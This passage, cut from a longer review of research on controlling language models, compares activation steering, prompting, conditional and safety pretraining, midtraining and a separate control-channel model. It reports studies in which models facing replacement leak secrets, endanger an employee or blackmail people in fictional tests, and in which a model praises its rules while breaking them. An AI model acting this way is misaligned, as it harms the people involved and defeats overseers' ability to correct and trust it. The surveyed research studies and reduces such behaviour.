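| Prompt without examples | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.10 | 3.27 | 3.47 |
| Difference of means | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
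| Trained vector (RePS) | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

For a broad aim, the steering vectors work as well as a prompt, and the trained vector is the best method in the middle column. For exact wording, the difference of means has no effect. Xu and colleagues report that, averaged over the whole benchmark, the score for the difference of means falls from 2.76 at the broadest level to 0.07 at the most detailed, while the trained vector's score falls from 2.94 to 1.72. Prompting stays around 3.0 at every level. Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

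Increasing the strength did not fix the vectors' poor results. For broad aims, the overall score first rose with strength, then fell as the answers became less relevant and less fluent. For exact wording, the vectors often missed the target even at strengths that had already made the answers worse. The automaton methods of the previous section guarantee that such requirements are met, and a plain request usually works too. The model can therefore write "hooray" where the user wants it, so the failure comes from the steering method. A likely reason is that the vector pushes equally on every token, while a particular word has to appear at one place.

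Steering also works poorly when the target requires specific knowledge. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and compared the results with prompting the same model, on a scale from 0 to 100. Difference-of-means steering scored 91 for personality traits, against 88 for prompting, and matched prompting for undesirable tendencies such as flattery and deception. But it scored only 67 for stock characters such as a pirate and 51 for public figures such as Marie Curie, while prompting scored 89 for both. The model evidently has the knowledge to imitate Curie, since it can do so when prompted, but adding a vector at one layer doesn't bring that knowledge out.

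Bas and Novak tested whether they could predict a vector's control over a behaviour from the distance between the two averages used to compute it, since a larger distance might mean a clearer direction. Over the 50 behaviours, distance had almost no correlation with success (−0.05). Collecting more examples was more useful. In their test with a vegan persona, a vector built from a larger set could be applied more strongly before answer quality collapsed.

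### Steering that imitates a prompt

A prompt also changes a model's activations, as steering does. Heyman and Vandeputte measured this change by running a model twice on the same reply, once with an instruction such as "flatter the user" in the prompt and once without it, and subtracting the activations. The prompt's steering effect was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others, whereas the usual steering vector has the same strength at every token.

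Their method, called Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), lets the strength vary. It changes the activations h of each token to

h + α × max(0, w·h + b) × z

where z is the steering vector and α the overall strength set by the user. The weights w and the constant b are learned, and they decide how strongly to steer each token. If w·h + b is −0.4 for one token, that token stays as it was. If it is 1.5 for the next, the method adds one and a half times the vector at α = 1. Training adjusts z, w and b until the activations resemble those that the prompt produced, using only replies in which the prompt had worked. The strongest version does this at every layer.

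On AxBench this version scored 0.87 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.12 on the larger, compared with 0.73 and 1.08 for prompting. It also beat prompting on undesirable personas, such as a flatterer, at the same level of coherence. The margin ranged from slight to clear across the three models tested. Results were mixed for formatting instructions, such as writing in a given number of sections. On the larger Gemma model, the best PSR variant followed 72 per cent of these instructions, compared with 86 per cent for prompting. Some of them contain a number, which a single vector per instruction type cannot represent.

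Combining a prompt with a PSR steering vector at one layer raised compliance from 86 to 93 per cent, with almost no loss of coherence. On Mistral 7B, the combination raised compliance from 62 to 86 per cent, but coherence fell from 82 to 76.

PSR's success depends on prompting, because its training data are replies in which a prompt has already had the desired effect. The method turns an ability the model learned in training into a vector with adjustable strength.

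### What steering damages

AxBench measures side effects only if they make an answer less relevant or less fluent. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added tests of knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, truthfulness, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. They tested 23 methods on both sizes of Gemma 2. Comparing methods at a single strength would favour those that happened to suit it, so they tried a range of strengths and plotted the presence of the concept against the average damage on 11 measures.

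No activation method on either model had a stronger effect than the better of the two prompting methods without causing more damage. This includes PSR, which added 1.30 points of concept presence on the larger model with an average loss of 0.12 after each measure was scaled by its range. The figures below come from 50 concepts on the smaller model, and all three gains and losses are on the 0-to-2 scale. The last column gives the share of the overall score's improvement that remained when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English.

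| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| PSR at every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

PSR's lead on AxBench therefore comes from expressing the concept more strongly, but its answers are less relevant. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the use. The average over 11 measures weights them equally, so someone who cares mainly about one of them may prefer a different method. With activation steering, a user can also keep increasing the strength beyond the most a prompt can achieve, an advantage that a single average does not capture.

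An operator can limit the damage by deciding how much accuracy loss to accept. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this for contrastive activation addition, the method that made Llama 2 praise a diet of desserts. The study covered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, each steered in both directions. For each case, Raj picked the strength with the largest effect that did not lower accuracy on any of three standard tests by more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then repeated the measurements at that strength on new questions.

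The effects on behaviour carried over well to new questions, but the capability limits were less reliable. With a limit of 1 point, only 37.5 per cent of the chosen settings still had their effect and stayed within the limit on the new questions. This share rose to 72.7 per cent with a limit of 3 points, but only to 76.8 per cent with 5. Some settings that passed still reduced abilities that the three tests did not cover.

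The low figure for the tightest budget may be partly due to chance. Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval, not just the measured loss, to stay within the budget. If a vector changes 4 per cent of the answers on a test of 1,500 questions, improving half and worsening half, the interval extends to about 1 point below zero, so a vector that did no net harm could fail. Even so, an operator who needs to guarantee less than 1 point of damage would have to test on many more questions.

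Steering for a shorter time reduces the damage. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) added the steering vector only at the last token of the prompt, or at five positions starting there. In one example, steering a single token towards refusal made the model open with "Sorry", and it continued to refuse without further steering. Across five tasks and four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the short version often kept much of the control of full steering and lost less accuracy on tests of knowledge and mathematics. It could even affect the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning.

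Zhu and Zhu compared steering with prompting and suggest that prompts are weaker when the request conflicts with what the model would otherwise do. For example, many models tend to put the result of a calculation in a box, a habit from mathematical training texts. Prompting worked well for getting a boxed answer, but steering was better for getting one in plain text. Steering also achieved stronger control on safety, while prompting did well on sentiment and politeness.

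### Where the weakness comes from

None of these studies includes a model whose developers built control in during pretraining. They rank ways of controlling a finished model, so low scores for every method would not prove that a model with built-in control does better. Cheng and colleagues also say their method cannot diagnose causes, because it treats the model as a black box. If SmolLM3-3B never writes a very informal story, the reason could be its training data, its size or the wording of the request.

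Some comparisons hold part of the system fixed, and they count against a purely architectural explanation. The Qwen models all generate one token at a time, yet the larger ones reached more levels of formality. A steering vector for exact wording had no effect on Gemma 2, but a prompt for the same wording worked. People using Stable Diffusion got closer to their goals when they could choose between pictures. A larger model or a better interface might only compensate for an architectural flaw, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's error of 0.25 is consistent with this. But the flaw would then have to explain only the control problems that remain after these improvements.

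Some evidence supports the idea that networks entangle concepts. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved a model's performance on unrelated tests, and that steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed the gain. Random disturbance would not depend on direction like this. Raj tested the idea more directly by checking whether the angle between the vectors for two behaviours predicted how steering one would change the other. It did, but only modestly, so overlap between directions is at most part of the cause.

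The prompting results also suggest that control can work without being present from the start of pretraining. Prompts scored around 3 out of 4 on exact wording, and they rely on an ability to follow instructions that the models in the text comparisons had gained in post-training. However, Castillo and colleagues' complaint is about control under pressure, and in most of these tests nothing in the input conflicts with the control. Xu and colleagues, for example, used single questions with one target at a time.

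## Does control trained in from the start beat fine-tuning later?

Several groups have trained control into models with an ordinary architecture during pretraining and compared them with models that were given it later. Most of these studies concern safety, so they measure control by how often a model produces text or chooses actions its developers do not want.

### Labels in the training text

Researchers call pretraining on labelled text conditional pretraining. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, took most of their labels from the source of the text, which saved them from annotating it by hand. They divided 140 gigabytes of text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put a code for the source, such as Wikipedia or Reviews, at the start of each. Some reviews also carried their star rating, and many web pages began with their address. Training then minimised the usual sum with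 the code c added:

−log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c)

Users set the control by putting a code in front of the prompt. Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote a product recommendation with a rating after the Reviews code and a scene with a screaming woman after the Horror code. Users could also invent a web address, because the model had learned how the parts of an address relate to the text that follows. For instance, a date in the address influenced the date of the article.

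But a fixed list of codes covers only some topics. When Dathathri and colleagues wanted to compare CTRL with their own method on seven topics, they found suitable codes for only five, with none for military matters or space.

Labels can also record quality. Suppose 1,000 training sentences begin with "The waiter was", and a classifier marks 900 of them as good and 100 as bad. An insult follows in 9 of the good sentences and 60 of the bad ones. An ordinary model learns to write an insult 6.9 per cent of the time. A model trained with the labels learns to do so 1 per cent of the time after the "good" label and 60 per cent of the time after the "bad" one. It still learns vocabulary and facts from the bad sentences, but a user who sets the label to "good" rarely sees the insults. The classifier runs before training, so generation needs no extra computation, but the model learns the classifier's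 mistakes as part of what each label means.

Labels can also speed up learning. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put web addresses in front of training documents and matched the performance of standard pretraining up to 33 per cent faster. Prompting with a suitable address also reduced harmful output. The researchers removed the addresses for the last part of training so that the model would work without them. They did not study whether the control survives post-training.

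*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) helps explain why the labels are removed. It uses artificial texts generated by 32 grammars, each with five levels and one of two possible sets of rules at each level. A full label identifies the grammar, but a model without labels has to infer it from the text. A model that always sees labels gets less practice at this inference, so it may do worse on a short prompt that has no label.

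### Feedback throughout pretraining or only at the end

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, made the first direct comparison between quality labels in pretraining and the same kind of feedback in fine-tuning. They used models with 124 million parameters, each trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The three tasks were avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information such as names and telephone numbers, and writing Python code that follows a standard style guide. They scored every sentence or line of code automatically and tagged it "good" or "bad" depending on whether the score passed a threshold.

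The researchers also tried four other ways of using the scores in pretraining. One dropped low-scoring documents, one trained the model to make bad text less probable, and two gave high-scoring text more weight. Tags gave the best overall balance between control and general ability. Tagging lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the model did slightly better than an ordinary one on a reading comprehension test. Dropping documents gave better code style than tags, but it moved the model's output furthest from that of a much stronger model on two of the three tasks.

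For the comparison of timing, Korbak and colleagues took models from partway through ordinary pretraining and used feedback for the rest of the training data. These are the results for personal information:

| When the model received feedback | Tokens with feedback | Personal details per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining | 3.3 billion | 1.3 |
| In the last half | 1.7 billion | 1.8 |
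| In the last tenth | 0.3 billion | 2.3 |

Using tags throughout pretraining also clearly beat adding feedback late when the goal was to reduce toxicity. On code style, the early version did better than both late versions, but Korbak and colleagues claim a significant gap only for the other two tasks.

They then had another language model write prompts designed to provoke unwanted output, and kept the most successful prompts as examples for the next round. On personal information, the model trained with tags from the start did as badly after ten rounds as a fine-tuned model did after one. But its scores kept getting worse, with no sign of levelling off.

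This experiment cannot settle the question of timing, because models that started later also received less feedback. In the table, the number of personal details falls steadily as the amount of feedback rises, and the same pattern could appear if timing made no difference. Korbak and colleagues conclude that control is closely tied to the quantity of feedback. To test timing alone, they would have had to give every model the same number of tagged tokens. The results still matter in practice, because developers who confine feedback to a short final stage usually give the model little of it. Even the last tenth of training is large compared with ordinary fine-tuning, which Korbak and colleagues put at between 0.1 and 1.6 per cent of the training budget in two earlier projects.

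### Safety data from the start

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined tags with changes to the training text, using a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers scored web pages for safety from 0, the safest, to 5. They rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 as explanations that put the subject in context, and pages that scored 4 or 5 as conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. They also turned those refusals into articles on why the requests were wrong. In the unsafe text that remained, they inserted a warning tag at about 5 per cent of positions.

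The system can monitor the warning tag's probability during generation. A procedure called SafeBeam keeps several unfinished candidate replies at once. At every step, it computes the model's probability of generating the tag as the next token of each candidate, discards the half with the highest probabilities, and continues with the most likely of the rest. If the tag's probabilities for four candidates are 0.30, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01, SafeBeam drops the first two even if they are the most fluent.

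All the models then received instruction tuning that included safety examples, after which they rarely complied with harmful requests. The differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned them further on school mathematics, which has nothing to do with safety:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
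| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same with refusals and moral education | 20.0% |
| The full recipe, including tags | 8.4% |

Removing unsafe text made the model less safe, perhaps because it never learned to recognise what it should refuse. This fits the earlier finding that tagging bad text can work better than removing it.

Maini and colleagues also tested tags that appeared only during instruction tuning. The success rate was about 30 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent for tags in pretraining. But the 8 per cent model seems to be the full recipe, whose other parts had already lowered the rate to 20 per cent. If so, tags cut the rate from 20 to about 8 per cent in pretraining and from 38.8 to about 30 per cent in instruction tuning. Pretraining still did better, but by much less than the direct comparison suggests. The pretrained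 model also saw tags in far more text.

### When in pretraining should it start?

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same kind of data and the same size of model, with 600 billion tokens of pretraining. One model received the safety data from the beginning. Others read only safe text for the first 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining, and another read only safe text throughout. The best starting point depended on how the researchers generated the replies:

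| Stage or test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Prompts optimised to defeat the model | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam relies on good estimates of when the warning tag is likely, and a model trained with the tag from the start has had the most training in predicting it. Its activations also separated safe from unsafe text most cleanly. For ordinary sampling, Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn safety more robustly after it has learned language in general, but they did not test this.

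Starting earlier also means training on more safety data, as in the experiment by Korbak and colleagues. But quantity alone cannot explain these results, because starting 20 per cent of the way through training often worked better than starting at the beginning. General ability varied little, with average scores on seven standard tests between 35.6 and 37.2 per cent.

The study compares different points during pretraining at which to introduce rewritten text, refusals and tags, so it provides little evidence on whether pretraining works better than fine-tuning. No model received them only after pretraining had finished. The model that never received them is a poor substitute for such a model, because it was trained only on safe text instead of ordinary web text. Starting 60 per cent of the way through pretraining still leaves 240 billion tokens, far more than most fine-tuning uses.

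In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) intervened much closer to the end of training. They generated documents, including news articles and science fiction, in which an AI is tempted to do something such as avoid shutdown but acts as its developers would want. They added these documents to the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, making up about 1 per cent of the text. They then asked each model to choose between a desirable and an undesirable action. In tests before post-training, adding the documents reduced the share of undesirable choices from 45 to 9 per cent on questions related to the documents, and from 40 to 6 per cent on questions from a textbook that had no matching documents.

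In another version, the researchers trained a model on a final billion tokens after its general training, half of them from the new documents. After the same post-training, this model made undesirable choices 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model that had seen such documents throughout. This difference of 2 percentage points is weak evidence for starting early, because the early model had seen roughly ten times as many of the documents and the researchers could not afford to repeat the training runs. Before post-training, adding the documents late had changed behaviour more than including them throughout.

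A developer can do this to an existing model without repeating its pretraining. But the documents change only the model's default behavior, and the user gets no tag or number to set.

### A test with the same data in both places

The cleanest evidence for starting early comes from a study of specialised knowledge, *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Maini and colleagues, 2026). It compared models with a billion parameters, using collections of about 300 million tokens of symbolic music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. One model was trained on a collection only in fine-tuning. Another was trained on it both in pretraining, where it was mixed into 200 billion tokens, and in fine-tuning. When the collection made up 5 per cent of the pretraining tokens, it was repeated about 33 times during pretraining.

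Baek and colleagues let fine-tuning repeat the collection for as long as performance on unseen text improved, so too few repetitions cannot explain the advantage of early exposure. Early exposure lowered the final prediction error by 2.0 per cent for music, 1.5 per cent for proofs and 0.8 per cent for chemistry. Despite these small differences, the model with early exposure needed up to 1.75 times less pretraining to reach the same error as one that saw the collection only in fine-tuning. On proofs, it also did better than a fine-tuning-only model three times its size.

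The explanation seems to be overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples instead of learning what they have in common. When fine-tuned on the specialised collection alone, the model begins to overfit after about five passes. In pretraining, the same examples are mixed with general text, which slows overfitting. Mixing general text into fine-tuning also helped, but including the specialised examples in pretraining still worked better.

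A collection of only 30 million tokens gave the best results when added in the last tenth of pretraining, because a full run repeated it too often. A collection of 3 million tokens led to overfitting even when added that late. Examples for a new control are often scarce, so this limit matters if the finding carries over to control. However, knowing chemistry is different from obeying an instruction, and the study did not test any instructions or tags that a user could change.

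### Training between the two stages

Midtraining is a compromise between training control in from the start and fine-tuning later. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took pretrained models, trained them on documents that discuss a specification of how they should behave, and then fine-tuned them on examples of that behaviour. The model is meant to learn from the documents why the examples are right.

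In a small demonstration, the researchers trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on different documents explaining why an assistant prefers certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One set of documents explained the preferences by affordability, and the other by a liking for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant expresses these cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable art and transport, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

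Li and colleagues also used a harder test, in which the model works as a company's email agent and discovers that it may be replaced. It can then leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this. The table gives the share of harmful actions in tests of this kind:

| Extra training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
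| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Midtraining also cut the fine-tuning data needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60. However, when Li and colleagues increased the fine-tuning data to 80,000 examples, Qwen3-32B did about as well without midtraining, as long as the examples included reasoning. Both versions then took almost no harmful actions, so the test could no longer show a difference between them.

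Other results are less encouraging. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. They used midtraining documents to teach the model to follow a charter of fair rules instead of choosing the cheapest crew. The fine-tuning examples were ambiguous because the crew chosen under the charter was always the cheapest one too. When the charter and the price later conflicted, a 110-billion-parameter model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

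The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, or 2 per cent, with cases in which the assistant chose the cheapest crew in violation of the charter. The model trained on this mix followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. In conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its rules would have missed the change.

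Midtraining also generalised only partly to rules that the fine-tuning examples never illustrated. The 110-billion-parameter model followed two such rules 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model trained on unrelated documents. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. Most conditions had a single training run, and the task is much simpler than real work.

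In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a similar weakness after reasoning training. The company trained one model the size of its o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of the documents from Tice and colleagues, a second on documents in which AIs behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then learned mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, without any safety training. The models still differed in the expected order on multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, but their average scores did not differ significantly on tasks they carried out as agents.

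In conversations, models trained on either kind of document did at least as well as models trained on neither, and the bad examples sometimes helped more than the good ones. OpenAI suggests that exposure to the subject alone may make it easier for a model to learn good behaviour later.

### How deep does post-training go?

Critics of added control often call post-training shallow. Sam and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety training mainly affected the first few tokens of a reply. This fits Zhu and Zhu's experiment, in which steering one token was enough to produce a refusal. If safety training changes little beyond the first few tokens, the rest of the reply still depends largely on what the model learned in pretraining. Harmless later training can also wear away safety that looked secure, as in the mathematics experiment by Maini and colleagues.

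But later training can also override what a model learned earlier, as the 164 examples in the charter experiment did. Those examples directly contradicted the charter, whereas the school mathematics in the other experiment was unrelated to harmful requests. Safety pretraining may therefore protect against unrelated training but not against training that teaches the opposite.

Better post-training can also change a model more deeply than the critics' examples suggest. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests. It concluded that the safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any examples of tool use, so in those tests the models relied on what they had learned from stories about AI.

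Researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting temptations similar to those in the test. Misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the model explaining its values, the figure fell to about 3 per cent. Just 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model advises a user with an ethical dilemma worked just as well as a far larger set of examples that resembled the test. These conversations also led to better behaviour in a broader assessment.

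Before fine-tuning, Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on a large set of documents about Claude's constitution, the text that describes its intended character, and on stories about well-behaved AIs. This reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement from such documents lasted through reinforcement learning, whereas most of the effect in OpenAI's experiment did not. The conflict could be due to the documents or to the later training, since the two companies differed in both and OpenAI deliberately left out safety training.

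Reinforcement learning can also produce lasting control. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic situations that called for beneficial behaviour. The gains extended to subjects outside the training data and persisted under adversarial pressure. A fair test of early control would compare it with fine-tuning of this quality, but Maini and colleagues compared their tags with a short round of instruction tuning.

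## Does a separate control channel hold better than prompts and steering vectors?

The pretraining studies so far sent their labels and documents through the same input as all other text. Castillo and colleagues gave two language models, Mancelle-3B and Mancelle-400M, a second input reserved for control, and trained them to use it from the first step of pretraining. Mancelle-3B has 844 labels, each of which can be positive, negative or absent, whereas Korbak and colleagues had used only two, "good" and "bad".

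### How Mancelle works

The control signal describes the text that is about to come. Castillo and colleagues derived it from the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in another model's activations. They prepared the signal in four steps:

1. They divided the training documents into segments of roughly 256 tokens and ran each segment separately through Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with a ready-made sparse autoencoder of 65,536 features. A feature counted as active if it appeared anywhere in the segment.
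2. They discarded features that were too rare, too common or too hard to interpret, which left 16,261.
3. They grouped features with similar descriptions and kept the groups that best covered the training text. This gave 844 units, which together cover 7,208 features.
4. For each segment, they took some of its most active units as positive signals and some inactive units as negative signals, on average about a dozen of each. The numbers varied at random, so that the model would not come to depend on a fixed count.

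The model has an encoder that processes the units and a decoder that writes the text. Every layer of the decoder reads the encoder's output through cross-attention, an operation that lets one network look up information in another. No connection runs from the decoder back to the encoder, so the text cannot change how the encoder represents the signal. The decoder still generates one token at a time, so Mancelle does not test LeCun's objection to autoregressive models.

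The decoder learns to use the channel because the signal contains information about text it has not yet seen. If Y is the next segment, C the text before it and F the signal, then reading the signal lowers the best achievable loss on the segment by

H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F) = I(Y; F | C)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and I is the information that the signal adds to the context. If the next segment is equally likely to be about cooking or planets, a signal that names the subject removes one bit of uncertainty. If the earlier text already makes cooking 95 per cent likely, the same signal removes only 0.29 bits on average, so it helps the model less.

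Castillo and colleagues therefore made their documents less predictable. They swapped in the continuation of a different document at 15 per cent of the boundaries between segments. For the negative units at these joins, they used units that the original continuation would have activated strongly. In a trial with 400-million-parameter models, this splicing strengthened steering by about 12 per cent at the highest setting without reducing fluency, but had little effect on robustness.

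Training minimises two losses at once:

total loss = text loss + 0.1 × unit loss

The text loss is the usual sum over tokens, with the signal as an extra condition. The unit loss measures how well the decoder predicts which units will be active in the next segment. If it gives a unit a probability of 0.8, the loss for that unit is −ln 0.8 (0.22) if the unit is active and −ln 0.2 (1.61) if it is inactive.

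When nobody sets the control, the model after each segment feeds the units with the highest and lowest of these predicted scores to the encoder as the next signal. A user steers by replacing some or all of this signal. The strength setting runs from 0, which keeps the model's own predictions, to 6, which overrides them completely.

There are two ways to obtain a signal for a new concept. One takes 144 example texts, half of which contain the concept, and computes the difference between the two halves' average unit activations, much as one computes a steering vector. The other needs only a sentence describing the concept. Software compares the sentence with the descriptions of the units, and a small trained network corrects the result. The correction raised the cosine similarity between this signal and the one computed from examples from 0.03 to 0.41, where 1 is a perfect match.

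After pretraining, the developers fine-tuned Mancelle on 1.25 million conversations. In about 29 per cent of them, another language model wrote the reply around an unrelated theme, so that Mancelle would learn to follow its control signal in conversation.

### Steering when nothing opposes it

Castillo and colleagues tested steering on 100 concepts from AxBench, using the benchmark's three scores, each from 0 to 2. They compared Mancelle-3B with three open models of similar size. Pythia-2.8B is the closest match in amount of pretraining data, with 300 billion tokens compared with about 500 billion for Mancelle. Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B were each pretrained on more than 10 trillion.

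They also fine-tuned two more versions of Pythia on the themed conversations. One was given the theme as an ordinary instruction in its prompt. The other was given a list of up to four of Mancelle's units, each with a level from 0 to 10, in the style of SteerLM.

| Model and method | Concept | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, signal from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| Mancelle-3B, signal from a sentence | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
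| Pythia, prompt | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia, LoRA for each concept | 0.89 | 1.85 | 1.17 |
| Pythia, difference of means | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Pythia trained on steering prompts | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Pythia trained on lists of units | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompt | 1.21 | 1.98 | 1.45 |

Mancelle steers far more strongly than Pythia does with an ordinary prompt. A steering vector on Pythia comes close to Mancelle only at a strength that destroys the answer. Mancelle's lead over prompted Qwen and SmolLM3 is within the margin of error, and its answers are less fluent than theirs.

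The version of Pythia trained on steering prompts beats Mancelle on all three measures. Castillo and colleagues point out that the test suits this version, because its instructions have the same form in training and testing, whereas Mancelle trained on signals taken from the reply itself. Still, strong steering does not require a separate channel or special pretraining, since fine-tuning on steering prompts alone raised Pythia's concept score from 0.45 to 1.61.

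Mancelle's strength setting also has an uneven effect. Unsteered replies score about 0.27 for the concept, because the judge sometimes finds traces of it by chance. With a signal from examples, the score is only 0.37 at a strength of 3, then rises to 0.57, 1.00 and 1.31 at strengths of 4, 5 and 6. A user who wants a moderate amount of a theme therefore has only a narrow range of strengths to choose from.

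Three people checked the AxBench judge by rating 150 replies. Their concept scores matched the judge's 60 per cent of the time and one another's 54 per cent of the time, so small differences in the table mean little.

### Steering when the input opposes it

The main argument for a separate control channel is robustness. Castillo and colleagues added input designed to remove the concept from the reply, then measured the concept score again on 50 concepts. In the first test, an automatic search produced the input as ordinary text, and in the second, a specially trained model did. A third test, meant to be unrealistically hard, allowed inputs that correspond to no real words.

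| Model and method | Before | After first text test | After second text test | After non-text test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, signal from examples | 1.33 | 1.23 | 1.33 | 1.06 |
| Mancelle-3B, signal from a sentence | 1.16 | 1.02 | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| Pythia trained on steering prompts | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.14 | 0.56 |
| Pythia trained on lists of units | 1.26 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt | 1.24 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
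| Qwen2.5-3B, difference of means | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompt | 1.22 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

The researchers measured the starting scores afresh for each test, and they differ from the first column by no more than 0.05.

In the first test, Mancelle kept 92 per cent of its concept score with a signal from examples and 88 per cent with a signal from a sentence. Prompted Qwen kept 26 per cent. Since unsteered replies score nearly 0.3, the prompt had almost no effect left. The replies were still usable, and Qwen's fluency rose from 1.56 to 1.71.

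The two specially trained versions of Pythia did much better than prompted Qwen, keeping 85 per cent with steering prompts and 73 per cent with lists of units. The version trained on steering prompts ended the first test with a higher score than Mancelle, 1.41 against 1.23, but fell behind in the harder tests. In the second test, the opposing text undid 21 of the 47 concepts that this version had clearly expressed, compared with 2 of the 37 expressed by Mancelle with a signal from examples.

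The steering vector on Qwen kept 84 per cent of its effect in the first test, nearly as much as Mancelle. A vector acts on the activations whatever the prompt contains, so, like Mancelle, it is partly protected from opposing text. However, it had less effect to begin with.

The prompted models may have collapsed partly because they were obeying the user. The steering instruction was in the user's message, together with the text that opposed it. If one user makes two conflicting requests, following the later one is not obviously a failure. The test would be harder, or perhaps easier, for Mancelle's rivals if the steering instruction came from a source that the model had learned to rank above the user.

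The control channel gives no general advantage once someone can edit the model's internals. Castillo and colleagues subtracted each concept's direction from the activations and measured how much of the concept score they could remove while keeping fluency at 80 per cent or more of its original level. With directions computed as a difference of means, Mancelle lost 39 per cent of the score with a signal from examples and 23 per cent with a signal from a sentence. Steering vectors on the three open models lost 51 to 65 per cent. Prompts held up best, losing only 10 to 16 per cent, although they were the weakest method against opposing text.

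Mancelle's score of 1.33 in the non-text test also depended on restricting the opposing input. Its decoder gives every token extra vectors that feed directly into 14 of its layers, and the researchers did not let the opposing input set these freely. When they removed this restriction, the score fell to 0.38. The other models have no such vectors, so the restriction made the comparison more even, but the drop shows that the decoder can still override its control signal.

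### A closer comparison at 400 million parameters

Pythia and Mancelle-3B differ in their training text and in many design details. For a closer comparison, Castillo and colleagues trained Mancelle-400M alongside two ordinary models on the same documents and with the same recipe. One had 399 million parameters, close to Mancelle-400M's 412 million. The other copied Mancelle-400M's decoder exactly but left out the encoder and cross-attention, so it had only 286 million.

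Mancelle-400M reached a concept score of 1.51 with a signal from examples. On the larger control model, prompting reached 0.76 and LoRA 0.93. Difference of means reached 1.43, but with a fluency of only 0.05. After each of four tests with opposing input, Mancelle scored between 1.25 and 1.50 with the same kind of signal, while no method on either control model scored above 0.93.

These absolute scores favour Mancelle, but the control models started with a smaller effect and kept about the same proportion of it as Mancelle. The small models are therefore good evidence that this kind of pretraining makes steering stronger, but weaker evidence that it makes steering more robust.

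The control models also seem to have missed the kind of training that helped Pythia most. They were fine-tuned on the same themed conversations, but apparently without any mention of the theme in the prompt, so a plain question about tax was followed by a reply full of nautical comparisons. A control model fine-tuned with the theme in its prompts might have come much closer to Mancelle.

### What the channel costs

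Mancelle scores lower on general benchmarks than comparable models. The ChatCORE score averages six tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and spelling, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.

| Model | ChatCORE |
|---|---|
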